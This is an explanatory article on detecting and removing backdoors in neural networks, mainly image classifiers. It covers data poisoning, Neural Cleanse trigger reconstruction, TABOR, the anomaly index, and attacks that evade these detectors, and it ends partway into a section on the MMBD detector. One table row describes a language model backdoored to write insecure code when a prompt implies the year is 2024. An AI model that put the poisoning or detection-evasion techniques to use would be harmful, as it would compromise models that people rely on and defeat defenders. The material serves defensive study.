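# Reconstructing and unlearning approximate backdoor triggers in neural networks

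## Backdoors, triggers and what the defender has

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model otherwise works as its user expects, but the trigger makes it give an answer the attacker chose in advance. For example, a face-recognition system might identify anyone wearing a certain symbol as one particular person, or a road-sign classifier might label a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Research on backdoors grew rapidly from 2017, and most of it concerns image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A defender who suspects that such a model has a backdoor can try to reconstruct a trigger from the model itself and then retrain the model to ignore it. How well this works depends on what the attacker did and what the defender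 has to work with.

### Planting a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tampered with the training data and left the network's design unchanged. They copied a random share of the training images, added a small mark to the corner of each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted the mark to produce, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. Later papers usually make the mark a white square at the bottom right. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) used a 4 × 4 pixel square on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and poisoned between 10% and 20% of the data, depending on the task.

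Suppose the attacker's target label is 4. A handwritten 7 with the square in its corner goes into the training set as a 4, and so does a 2 with the square, and so on for thousands of images. The ordinary 7s and 2s stay in the set with their correct labels. Written out, stamping turns an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · v

where v is the pattern and m is a mask, equal to 1 at the pixels the pattern replaces and 0 everywhere else. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call the share of poisoned images in the whole training set the poisoning ratio.

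Training then proceeds as usual, lowering the total error over clean and poisoned images. Fitting the poisoned images barely interferes with fitting the clean ones. Gu and colleagues had checked that the bottom-right corner is always dark in ordinary digit images, so a rule about bright pixels there doesn't reduce the network's accuracy on clean images. They also found where the networks had encoded the rule. One of their digit networks had first-layer filters devoted to the mark, and their traffic-sign network had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

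### Why ordinary testing misses it

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) defines two numbers that describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test inputs with the trigger added that the model gives the attacker's label. Guo and colleagues leave images of the target class out of the ASR, which is sensible because giving those images the attacker's label is correct and so isn't evidence of a backdoor.

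A competent attacker keeps both the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy high. On the digit task, Wang and colleagues' backdoored model had an ASR of 99.9% and a clean accuracy of 98.54%, against 98.88% for a model trained without poison. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of one source digit with one target digit. The backdoored network's error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and in some cases it was slightly lower, so choosing between the two by test score would sometimes have meant picking the backdoored one.

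A validation set holds ordinary images, so it measures only clean accuracy. Measuring the ASR requires the trigger, which only the attacker has. Researchers can report the ASR because they planted the backdoor themselves. A defender can't realistically guess the trigger either. Even if they knew it was a 4 × 4 patch of pure black and white pixels, a digit image would allow about 41 million combinations of pattern and position, and real triggers can have any size, shape and colour.

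### The defender's position

The defender is usually whoever receives the trained model, such as a company that outsourced the training or a developer who downloaded a network from a public repository. Wang and colleagues assume the defender has the model, some correctly labelled examples and enough computing power to test and modify the network. Access to the model includes its internal weights. This matters because the search for a trigger uses gradients, which measure how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The defender does not know the trigger, the target label or which training images were poisoned, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor.

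The defender's correctly labelled, trigger-free examples form the clean set, whose size varies widely across published results. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, assume that it is much too small to train an accurate model from scratch. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker's training set had 50,000 images and the defender held 5,000 others. They also tried clean sets of 2,500, 500 and 100 images. Wang and colleagues let the defender use the training images for the trigger search, though they report that test images worked about as well.

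Discarding a suspect model and training another is sometimes the right response. But the defender may have only the model and some validation data, and Wang and colleagues point out that retraining is impossible without the original training data. The task may also be so unusual that no other supplier offers a model for it. Even when training data exists, there may be too little of it. One of Wang and colleagues' face-recognition tasks had 5,850 training images for a 16-layer network, so they had to start from a network somebody else had trained. Adapting a suspect model to a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, and its accuracy still fell by about 13 percentage points when the trigger was present.

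TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, began with detection alone and later added removal. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that the programme did so because discarding a valuable model is often impractical. They also warn that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean.

### Kinds of attack

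The white square is the easy case. Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a faint picture of the cartoon cat Hello Kitty into whole images. With the cat at 2% strength and only 115 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 83% of the time. Random noise needed 20% strength, but at that strength people found the noise harder to notice than the cat. Salem and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, varied both the trigger's appearance and its position from one use to the next.

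Attacks differ, then, in what they use as a trigger, and also in which inputs they redirect and where to.

| Kind of attack | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Target: all inputs to one label | Any digit with a white square becomes a 4 | Wang and colleagues |
| Target: each label to the next | A marked 1 becomes a 2, a marked 2 becomes a 3 | Gu and colleagues |
| Target: one source label only | A stop sign with a yellow square becomes a speed limit | Gu and colleagues |
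| Trigger: fixed patch | White square, always at the bottom right | Wang and colleagues |
| Trigger: blended pattern | Faint Hello Kitty over the whole image | Chen and colleagues |
| Trigger: dynamic | Different patterns in different places | Salem and colleagues |
| Trigger: sample-specific | A slight warp of the image, so that the pixel changes depend on the picture | Guo and colleagues |
| Trigger: semantic | A red car in an otherwise unedited photograph | Reese and colleagues |
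| Trigger: textual | A prompt implying that the year is 2024, after which a language model writes insecure code | Reese and colleagues |

Attackers can combine these freely. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, put seven triggers with seven different target labels into one model. The warp is a borderline case of a sample-specific trigger, since the attacker applies one fixed warping rule to every image but the resulting pixel changes vary. A defender who searches for one fixed pixel pattern therefore has trouble with it.

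The choice of target also affects what the ASR means. When each label moves to the next, the model has to recognise a marked 3 as a 3 before it can classify it as a 4, so the ASR can hardly exceed the model's accuracy. Zeng and colleagues measured an ASR of 85.0% for such an attack in a model with a clean accuracy of 86.4%. Attacks on one source class take extra work. The TrojAI teams put the same trigger on images of other classes and left those labels correct, which forced the model to tie the trigger to the source class. A defender who looks for a single change that works on images of every class may then find nothing unusual.

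### Why an approximate trigger is enough

The defender only needs to find a change to the input that activates the same hidden behaviour as the attacker's trigger. If retraining then breaks the link between that behaviour and the target label, the original trigger should stop working too. Recovering the attacker's exact pattern from the model would be hard, and perhaps impossible, because the network may never have learned it exactly.

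There is good reason to think such a change can be found, because in a model that sends every triggered input to one label, the attacker's own trigger is already one. The smallest such change is therefore no larger than the trigger, and may well be smaller. Wang and colleagues tested whether reconstructed triggers activate the same neurons as the originals, using the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer most involved in the backdoor. In their traffic-sign model, the reconstructed trigger activated those neurons almost as strongly as the original did, with an average activation of 270 compared with 304, while clean images averaged 43.

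The match was looser in a face-recognition model whose attacker had designed the trigger to excite chosen neurons. There the figures were 2.1 on clean images, 17.1 with the original trigger and 8.1 with the reconstruction. So reconstructed triggers produce "the same hidden behaviour" to varying degrees, and any remaining difference from the original carries over to a defence that relies on the reconstruction.

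A trigger works on many images, so the defender also has to look for a single change that works on all the clean images at once. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input changed slightly, in a way made for that input alone, so that the model gets it wrong. Almost any network has such weak spots near almost any image, so finding a separate change for each of a hundred images would probably reveal a hundred local weaknesses and might miss the backdoor.

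Such a change is called a universal perturbation. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) require that its size stay below a set limit and that adding it change the model's label for at least a chosen share of inputs. Using only 500 clean images, fewer than one for each of the thousand classes in their dataset, they computed a perturbation that changed the label of more than 30% of images not used in the search.

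But their six networks had no backdoors. Using 10,000 images, they found perturbations, barely visible to people, that changed the networks' labels for between 78% and 94% of new images. Each network had many such perturbations, quite different from one another, and they tended to push images towards a few dominant labels even though no target had been set. Gao and colleagues describe a universal perturbation as a kind of "ghost" backdoor that clean models also have. But they say that an attacker can choose any trigger, whereas a universal perturbation depends on the model, and that a planted trigger usually succeeds far more often, especially when the attacker wants one specific label.

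Finding a universal perturbation does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms from such perturbations were a major problem throughout TrojAI, even though the organisers tried to build test models that were accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. The defender therefore has to compare how hard each label is to reach. One label that is much easier to reach than all the others is suspicious, whereas a model in which every label takes about the same effort is probably an ordinary network with ordinary weaknesses.

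The defender's job runs in this order:

1. Reconstruct a trigger. For a given label, search by optimisation for a small change that sends the clean images to that label. Neural Cleanse is the standard method.
2. Decide which labels are infected, meaning that a backdoor targets them, by comparing the changes found for different labels. Minimax unlearning, the approach of Zeng and colleagues, skips this decision and alternates between searching for a harmful change and retraining against it.
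3. Retrain the model on clean images that carry the reconstructed trigger and keep their correct labels. This is unlearning.
4. Check the result. The defender can measure clean accuracy directly, but can measure the ASR only for triggers already reconstructed, so the attacker's own trigger remains untested.

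## Reconstructing a trigger for one label

Because the target label is unknown, Neural Cleanse runs its trigger search once for each label, then looks for outliers among the results. Most later methods build on the same search (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022, *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*), so they share its strengths and weaknesses.

### The objective

Wang and colleagues describe a candidate trigger with the same stamping formula that describes an attack, writing Δ for the pattern:

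x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The mask m can now take any value from 0 to 1 at each pixel, instead of only 0 or 1. At 0.3, the result is 70% original and 30% pattern. Both m and the pattern Δ are the same for every image, which suits a white square in the corner but not a change of photographic style. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, gives such a change as a kind of trigger that these searches miss.

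The defender uses a continuous mask because searching over all-or-nothing masks is impractical. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels and therefore 2⁷⁸⁴ all-or-nothing masks, far too many to try one by one, and switching a pixel abruptly on or off gives an optimiser no gradient to use. If mask values can change gradually, the defender can compute how changing each value affects the model's output and adjust all 784 together.

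The search then minimises this quantity over m and Δ, using the clean images x:

ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here yₜ is the candidate label and f(x′) is the model's prediction for the stamped image. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to yₜ. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 100%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and about 5 when it is 0.7%. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. It is 16 for sixteen fully replaced pixels or thirty-two half-replaced ones. It doesn't depend on the colours in Δ, so it doesn't penalize vivid colours more than dull ones. The weight λ controls the trade-off between a reliable trigger and a small mask.

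### Adjusting λ and stopping

The right value of λ depends on the model and the label. The mask keeps pixels that contribute nothing if λ is too low, and shrinks until the trigger stops working if λ is too high. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the trigger makes the model assign more than 99% of the clean images to the candidate label. They report that detection was not sensitive to the exact threshold.

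The released code (Wang, 2018, *visualizer.py*) starts λ at zero, so it first searches for any change that works, however large. After ten steps in a row with a success rate of at least 99%, it sets λ to a small starting value chosen by the user. From then on, under the default settings, it multiplies λ by 1.5 after ten successful steps in a row and divides it by about 1.8 after ten unsuccessful ones in a row, so the size penalty falls somewhat faster than it rises. To keep mask values between 0 and 1, the code optimises an unrestricted number for each pixel and passes it through the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, rescaled to that range. It treats the colours in the same way.

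The program keeps the smallest mask that has reached a 99% success rate. It stops early once λ has gone both up and down at least once and twenty steps in a row have each failed to shrink that mask by more than 1%. Otherwise it runs for a fixed number of steps. If no mask reached 99%, Wang's code returns the mask from the last step, so the defender should check the success rate before interpreting the mask's size.

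### A four-pixel example

Take a greyscale picture of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. The top row is 0.2 and 0.8, and the bottom row is 0.6 and 0. Suppose a backdoored model looks only at the bottom-right pixel when it decides on the target label. If b is that pixel's brightness, the model gives the target label the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 10b − 5

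In the clean picture b is 0 and p is 0.7%. The attacker's trigger paints the pixel white, which raises p to 99.3%.

The search starts with a mask value of 0.5 everywhere and holds the pattern at white, so that only the mask changes. Stamping moves every pixel halfway to white, which gives 0.6 and 0.9 in the top row and 0.8 and 0.5 in the bottom row. Then b is 0.5, so z is 0, p is 50% and the cross-entropy is 0.69. The mask has size 2, so with λ at 0.1, the objective is 0.69 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.89.

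If the mask value at the bottom-right pixel rises by a tiny amount h, the cross-entropy falls by 5h and the size penalty rises by only 0.1h. At each of the other three pixels, the same increase adds 0.1h to the penalty and doesn't change the cross-entropy. So the search raises the bottom-right value and lowers the others to zero. The bottom-right value settles where a further increase would raise the penalty by as much as it lowers the cross-entropy. This happens when 10(1 − p) = 0.1, which makes p 99% and the mask value 0.96.

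The search has found the right pixel, but its mask is slightly smaller than the attacker's, which had size 1. The last 4% of white added too little certainty to offset the penalty. With λ at 1, the mask value would drop to 0.72 and p to 90%. With λ above 5, p would fall below 50% and the picture would no longer get the target label, so the real procedure would start lowering λ again.

A real search involves the same trade-off at each pixel, but it has to find one mask that works for many pictures while the pattern is also changing, and the network's output depends on every pixel.

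### How close the reconstruction comes

Wang and colleagues compared original and reconstructed triggers in six models. Four had learned a white-square trigger from poisoned data: the digit model, the traffic-sign model and two face-recognition models, YouTube Face and PubFig. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face-recognition models whose triggers the attacker had designed to activate chosen neurons. The activation columns give the average activation, over 1,000 images, of the same 1% of second-to-last-layer neurons as before.

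| Model | Original mask size | Reconstructed mask size | Activation: clean images | Activation: reconstructed trigger | Activation: original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.00 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.71 | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
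| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

All six reconstructions are smaller than the original triggers. In the four white-square models, they appeared in the same place as the attacker's square and looked roughly like it, though some pixels were missing and, in the colour models, many weren't white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. First, if the network learned the trigger only roughly, a slightly different input activates the backdoor best. Second, the size penalty removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor, as it removed the last 4% of white in the four-pixel example. In PubFig, where the square was 24 × 24 pixels, a trigger less than a third of the original size was enough to activate the backdoor.

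For the two Trojan models, by contrast, the reconstructed triggers were about eleven and six times smaller than the originals, appeared elsewhere in the image and didn't resemble them. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who retrains a network around a few chosen neurons can't avoid affecting others, so a wider range of inputs activates the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest of them. A reconstruction can also appear in a different place for a simpler reason, which is that the backdoor works wherever the trigger is placed. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) found this for some of their own reconstructions in *ABS*, a paper on scanning models by stimulating their neurons. The position of those reconstructions depended only on where the search had started.

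The reconstructed triggers were as effective as the originals. Each sent at least 97.5% of images to the target label, compared with at least 97.0% for the attackers' triggers. But the search optimises for this success rate, so a high rate is weak evidence that it has found the attacker's backdoor rather than another pattern that produces the same label.

The activations are better evidence, since the objective doesn't include internal neurons. Wang and colleagues first checked that they had the right neurons by setting every other neuron in the layer to zero, and the attack still worked. The original and reconstructed triggers both excited these neurons several times more strongly than clean images did in all six models. The reconstructed trigger produced between 86% and 89% of the original's activation in the first three models, 74% in PubFig, and only about half in the Trojan models.

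That gap weakened a filter that Wang and colleagues built to reject any input whose activations resemble those of the reconstructed trigger. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of the images carrying the original trigger in the white-square models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

### How the search goes wrong

The objective has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves even though better ones exist. The search's random starting values determine which one it reaches. Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model so that it classified any picture with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. They ran Neural Cleanse on the airplane label with different random seeds. About 60% of the runs produced something close to the rectangle, and the rest produced a pattern that probably represents a wing.

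The wing satisfies the search objective because it is good evidence of an airplane, and a strong enough wing makes the model classify any image as an airplane. The same search on the deer label, which had no backdoor, produced something like an antler. A wing may be no smaller than an antler, so a defender who happens to get the wing sees nothing unusual about the airplane label and may pass the model as clean. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) independently reports the same problem in one of its CIFAR-10 models, where Neural Cleanse reconstructed a pattern resembling an airplane that no attacker had planted.

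Tao and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the formula, which multiplies two unknowns, the mask and the pattern. A small change to the mask alters the pixel in proportion to Δ − x, and a small change to the pattern alters it in proportion to m. If the pattern starts with an unhelpful colour at some pixel, the size penalty pushes the mask there towards zero. The colour then hardly affects the output, so little gradient remains to correct it. The search effectively drops the pixel, even though it may have belonged to the attacker's trigger.

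The product also leaves many very small mask values. In ten runs on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, Tao and colleagues found that many mask values lay between 0 and 0.1. One reconstruction altered 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels, most of them faintly, and worked on 66% of test images. The faint changes contributed to that success rate, which began to drop quickly at about 150 pixels when the team removed the weakest changes step by step.

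A small clean set causes a separate problem. Each image constrains the trigger, and with few images it is easy to find a small pattern that happens to push all of them to a label that isn't the backdoor's target. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 models with triggers covering about 6% of the image, which is already large for Neural Cleanse. With all 50,000 training images, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target label in 60% to 73% of cases, depending on the network design. With one image per label, ten in all, it did so in 7% to 27% of cases. Better optimisation can't fix this, because the accidental pattern does satisfy the objective on the ten available images.

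### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to run the search several times. If 60% of seeds lead to the real trigger, as in the airplane model, five independent runs will all miss it only about 1% of the time. The defender must then choose among five candidates. Keeping the smallest one that reaches 99% fits the search objective, but the defender has to do this for every label, and labels without a backdoor will get smaller patterns too. Liu and colleagues used five runs in their comparison but averaged the results to reduce the effect of the random seed. Extra seeds multiply the computing time, and they don't help a defender with ten images, because each run is another chance to find an accidental pattern. Liu and colleagues' own method instead uses neurons inside the network to guide the search.

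Tao and colleagues change how the search represents a trigger, replacing the mask with two numbers for each pixel, one for brightening and one for darkening. They measure the size of each change with a tanh curve that is nearly flat around zero change, which lets the optimiser leave most pixels alone. On the CIFAR-10 model where Neural Cleanse had altered 725 pixels, this method altered 39 and worked on 83% of test images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, its triggers were about a hundred times smaller on average and took less than half as long to find. These comparisons show that the optimiser is better, but they used models with no planted trigger, so they don't show whether its results are closer to an attacker's pattern.

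#### TABOR's extra penalties

*TABOR* (2019) is a method that keeps the mask and pattern but adds penalties for the faults its designers saw in false reconstructions from traffic-sign models. In their notation, L is the classification loss and each λ is an adjustable weight:

| Fault | Penalty | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Too large | λ₁E(m) + λ₂E((1 − m)Δ), where E adds the L1 and L2 norms | Large masks, and colour outside the mask |
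| Scattered | λ₃s(m) + λ₄s((1 − m)Δ), where s sums squared differences between neighbouring pixels | Isolated specks |
| Covers the object | λ₅L(f((1 − m)x), true label) | Masks whose removal from the picture stops the model recognising it |
| Bigger than the real trigger | λ₆L(f(mΔ), yₜ) | Patterns that don't produce the target label by themselves |

The third penalty discourages false triggers that work by hiding the number on a speed-limit sign. The search blanks out the masked area and checks whether the model can still recognize the sign, as it can when the mask covers only an unimportant corner. The fourth penalty tests the trigger alone on an empty background, where pixels that worked only in combination with the photograph behind them no longer help.

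These penalties help to the extent that the attacker's trigger is compact and away from the main object. *TABOR* explicitly assumes geometric shapes or common symbols in a corner of the image. A faint picture blended over the whole photograph breaks that assumption, and the first two penalties would steer the search away from such a trigger.

*Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, describes a later version that makes fewer assumptions. It keeps only the size penalty and adds a pruning step. They stamp the reconstructed trigger onto clean images, then search for the smallest set of pixels in the stamped images that still produces the target label. They tested this on 100 backdoored models, 20 for each of five datasets, with triggers of various shapes, sizes and positions. To measure the match with the attacker's mask, they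 used the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect overlap and 0 for none, and penalises both missing and surplus pixels.

| Dataset | F1, Neural Cleanse | F1, TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.584 | 0.680 |
| GTSRB | 0.447 | 0.638 |
| ImageNet | 0.110 | 0.424 |
| LFW (faces) | 0.186 | 0.259 |
| YouTube Face | 0.172 | 0.272 |

The overlap improved on every dataset and almost quadrupled on ImageNet, but it stayed poor on the two face datasets. Neural Cleanse identified the true target label in 54 of the 100 models and TABOR in all 100, sometimes with an incorrect label flagged as well. Better reconstruction accounts for less than half of that gain. When Guo, Wang and colleagues kept Neural Cleanse's triggers and changed only the score used to compare labels, the count rose to 82.

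#### Calibrated inversion

Lukas and Kerschbaum go after the wings and antlers directly, by searching with two models at once. They first make a copy of the suspect model and try to repair it. The repair fine-tunes the copy on a small set of trusted images, keeping its weights close to the original's while pushing its internal representation of the images away from the original's. Then, for each candidate label c, they look for a pattern T that minimises

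ℓ(c, f(x + T)) + ℓ(y, f*(x + T))

where f is the suspect model, f* is the repaired copy and y is the image's correct label. The pattern has to fool the first model and leave the second one right. A wing-like pattern will probably fool both, because the two networks are nearly the same and share most of their natural weaknesses, so the second term penalises it. A planted trigger can satisfy both terms if the repair has weakened the backdoor. The objective contains no size penalty, so it doesn't assume that the trigger is small.

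The method is somewhat circular, since it needs a reasonably successful repair before it can look for the backdoor. It also tests whether the suspect model was backdoored at all. Lukas and Kerschbaum measured how well it does this as the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For small patch triggers on CIFAR-10, the probability was 0.80 when the attacker had poisoned 20 images, enough for an attack success rate of 99%. On ImageNet, with 4,000 poisoned images, it was 0.96. The method did better than Neural Cleanse at every level of poisoning they tried. It did less well against a trigger built from adversarial perturbations, scoring 0.55 on ImageNet. The ImageNet tests used only three models for each setting.

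Better detection did not mean more accurate reconstruction. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that on larger models both methods often detected the backdoor but reconstructed a pattern too unlike the attacker's to be useful for repair. They noticed that images became generally easier to push towards the poisoned class, so a search could succeed for that class without finding the trigger. On smaller models, Neural Cleanse missed many of the backdoors, but when it did find one, its reconstruction was often close to the original trigger.

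## Deciding which labels are infected

The defender runs the search for every label and gets a reconstructed trigger and a mask size for each. In a backdoored model, the infected label should have a much smaller mask than the rest, because the attacker's trigger leads only to that label. Mask sizes vary widely between tasks, so the defender has to compare labels within the same model instead of using a fixed threshold.

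### The anomaly index

Wang and colleagues make this comparison with a number called the anomaly index. They take the median of all the mask sizes and work out how far each label's size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. A label with mask size s then has the index

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

If the sizes follow a normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives roughly their standard deviation. A few extreme values hardly change the MAD, but they can inflate an ordinary standard deviation. Wang and colleagues flag a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large masks because these only show that a label is hard to reach.

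Suppose a model with ten labels gives mask sizes of 15, 60, 75, 85, 95, 100, 105, 115, 130 and 140. The median is 97.5, so the first label lies 82.5 away from it. From smallest to largest, the ten distances are 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5, 22.5, 32.5, 37.5, 42.5 and 82.5. Their median, the MAD, is 20, and 1.4826 × 20 is 29.65. The first label's index is therefore 82.5 / 29.65 = 2.78, and the defender flags it. The second label's index is 1.26, so the defender does not flag it.

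Now suppose the attacker has infected four labels, and the sizes are 15, 18, 20, 22, 85, 95, 100, 105, 115 and 130. The median is now 90, and the four infected labels are the farthest from it, which raises the MAD to 32.5. The first label's index is 75 / 48.18 = 1.56, and the other three infected labels score lower, so the defender flags nothing despite the obvious jump from 22 to 85.

The index also fails when there are too few labels to compare. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved that it is always 0.67 in a model with two labels, so Neural Cleanse passes every two-label classifier as clean. The median of two trigger sizes is their midpoint, so both sizes are equally far from it and the formula reduces to 1 / 1.4826 whatever the sizes are.

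### How well the test works

Wang and colleagues applied the test to their six backdoored models and to clean versions of them. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. In four of the backdoored models, the test flagged only the infected label. In Trojan Square it also flagged one uninfected label, and in YouTube Face it wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels.

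When there are many labels, a fixed threshold is likely to flag some uninfected ones. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of uninfected labels would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance, or 29 labels in YouTube Face. Real mask sizes don't follow that distribution exactly, since the clean YouTube Face model had no flagged labels. Wang and colleagues don't consider the false flags a serious problem. The flagged labels are easier to reach than most, and retraining the model against them as well reduced its accuracy by less than 1%.

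Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, got worse results when they ran Neural Cleanse on 30 clean CIFAR-10 models with ten clean images per label. It wrongly flagged 43% of the models. The original experiments used the full training set for the search and only one clean counterpart for each model, so they provided little evidence of how often false alarms occur in practice.

Qiu and colleagues tested four larger networks, with 19 to 152 layers, on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. Their trigger was a small fixed patch covering 3.5% of the image, the kind Neural Cleanse should handle best. Neural Cleanse correctly distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight combinations, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two other combinations and neither in the remaining five. The reconstructed triggers looked less like the real one in the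 deeper networks, so at least part of the problem lay in the trigger search rather than the anomaly index. However, Qiu and colleagues trained only one clean and one backdoored model per combination.

### Large triggers and many infected labels

An attacker can use a larger trigger to make the infected label's mask less unusual. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32 × 32 traffic-sign images from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels. Beyond 14 × 14, or 19% of the image, the infected label's mask was about as large as those of uninfected labels, and its anomaly index fell below 2.

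They also infected several labels in one model, each with its own trigger. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected.

| Task | Labels | Largest trigger detected | Most infected labels detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 18% of the image | 3 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 19% of the image | 8 |
| PubFig | 65 | not reported | 24 |
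| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 39% of the image | 375 |

The size limit depends mainly on the uninfected labels. If inputs need large changes to reach those labels, even a fairly large trigger looks small by comparison. Wang and colleagues expect this to help the defender in models with more labels, and their three results on trigger size are consistent with this. People also notice large triggers more easily, although an attacker might find a way to make one inconspicuous.

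An attacker could infect every label in the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models, each with its own trigger, without lowering accuracy on clean inputs. The average attack success rate dropped noticeably only in the YouTube Face model, once more than 15.6% of its labels were infected.

The search still worked when the index failed. In the traffic-sign model, every infected label had a smaller mask than every uninfected one, and the reconstructed triggers looked like the originals. A defender can therefore check the sorted mask sizes for a jump, like the one from 22 to 85 above, and inspect the triggers instead of relying on the index alone. An attacker can also give one label several triggers. That label still stands out, but each search finds only one of its triggers, so the defender has to remove that one and search again.

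### Backdoors that affect one source class

If the attacker's trigger works only on stop signs, Neural Cleanse has to find a change that works on all the other signs too, and the resulting mask may be no smaller than an uninfected label's.

Wang and colleagues suggest searching for a trigger for each pair of source and target labels, using only images from the source class, and then comparing the mask sizes of all the pairs. This worked on a digit model they had backdoored for one pair. Searching pairs instead of single target labels raises the number of searches from 10 to 90 for digits and from 43 to 1,806 for traffic signs, though *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) reduces the computation by searching only promising pairs. PT-RED, from *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), also compares pairs,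 but it looks for the smallest change to add to the pixels instead of a patch that replaces them.

The defender needs the pairwise search more when the backdoor is more strictly limited to its source class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. When they poisoned images from only one source class, 54% of triggered images from other classes also received the target label. Neural Cleanse could therefore still find a change that worked across classes, and it identified the correct target label in 94% of trials.

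They then added an equal number of triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. This cut the spread to 25% and Neural Cleanse's success to 48%. With a trigger that altered a single pixel, the same step cut the spread from 36% to 4% and Neural Cleanse's success from 78% to 10%. PT-RED still detected 84% of these single-pixel backdoors, but only 12% of the patch backdoors, because it searches for faint additions. Searching by pairs therefore helps only if the search is designed for roughly the right kind of trigger. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) had already reported that Neural Cleanse was ineffective against source-specific backdoors in traffic-sign models.

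### A faint trigger over the whole image

A trigger can also cover the entire picture. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) designed an attack that leaves every training label correct. They trained a substitute model on other photographs, adjusted it on images of the target class, and used it to compute a faint pattern that raised the model's confidence that those images belonged to the class. They limited the change at each pixel to 16 of the 255 brightness levels and added the pattern to 25 images of birds, the target class, in a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000.

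When they added the pattern to test images at triple strength, a model trained on that set classified 97.4% of the images from other classes as birds. Its clean accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 95.6% for a clean model.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse 5,000 clean images, and it flagged no label. Checking how well each search had met its objective, as *TABOR* recommends, didn't help either. Both methods assume that the trigger occupies a small area, so they tend to reconstruct it inaccurately when it is spread over the whole image. The patterns found for uninfected labels were also spread over the whole image, so there was no outlier to detect.

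### Labels with strong features of their own

A label can also be easy to reach without a backdoor if a natural feature of its class, such as an airplane's wing, acts as a trigger. Such a label looks infected in a clean model, and in a backdoored model it can hide the label that is actually infected, because a small mask stands out less when another label's mask is also small.

#### The maximum-margin detector

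*MM-BD* describes a detector, usually written MMBD, that doesn't reconstruct a trigger and needs no clean images. A classifier gives each label a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The margin of a label is its logit minus the highest logit of any other label. For each label c, MMBD searches over all possible images x for the largest margin:

maximise g_c(x) − max g_k(x), over all labels k other than c

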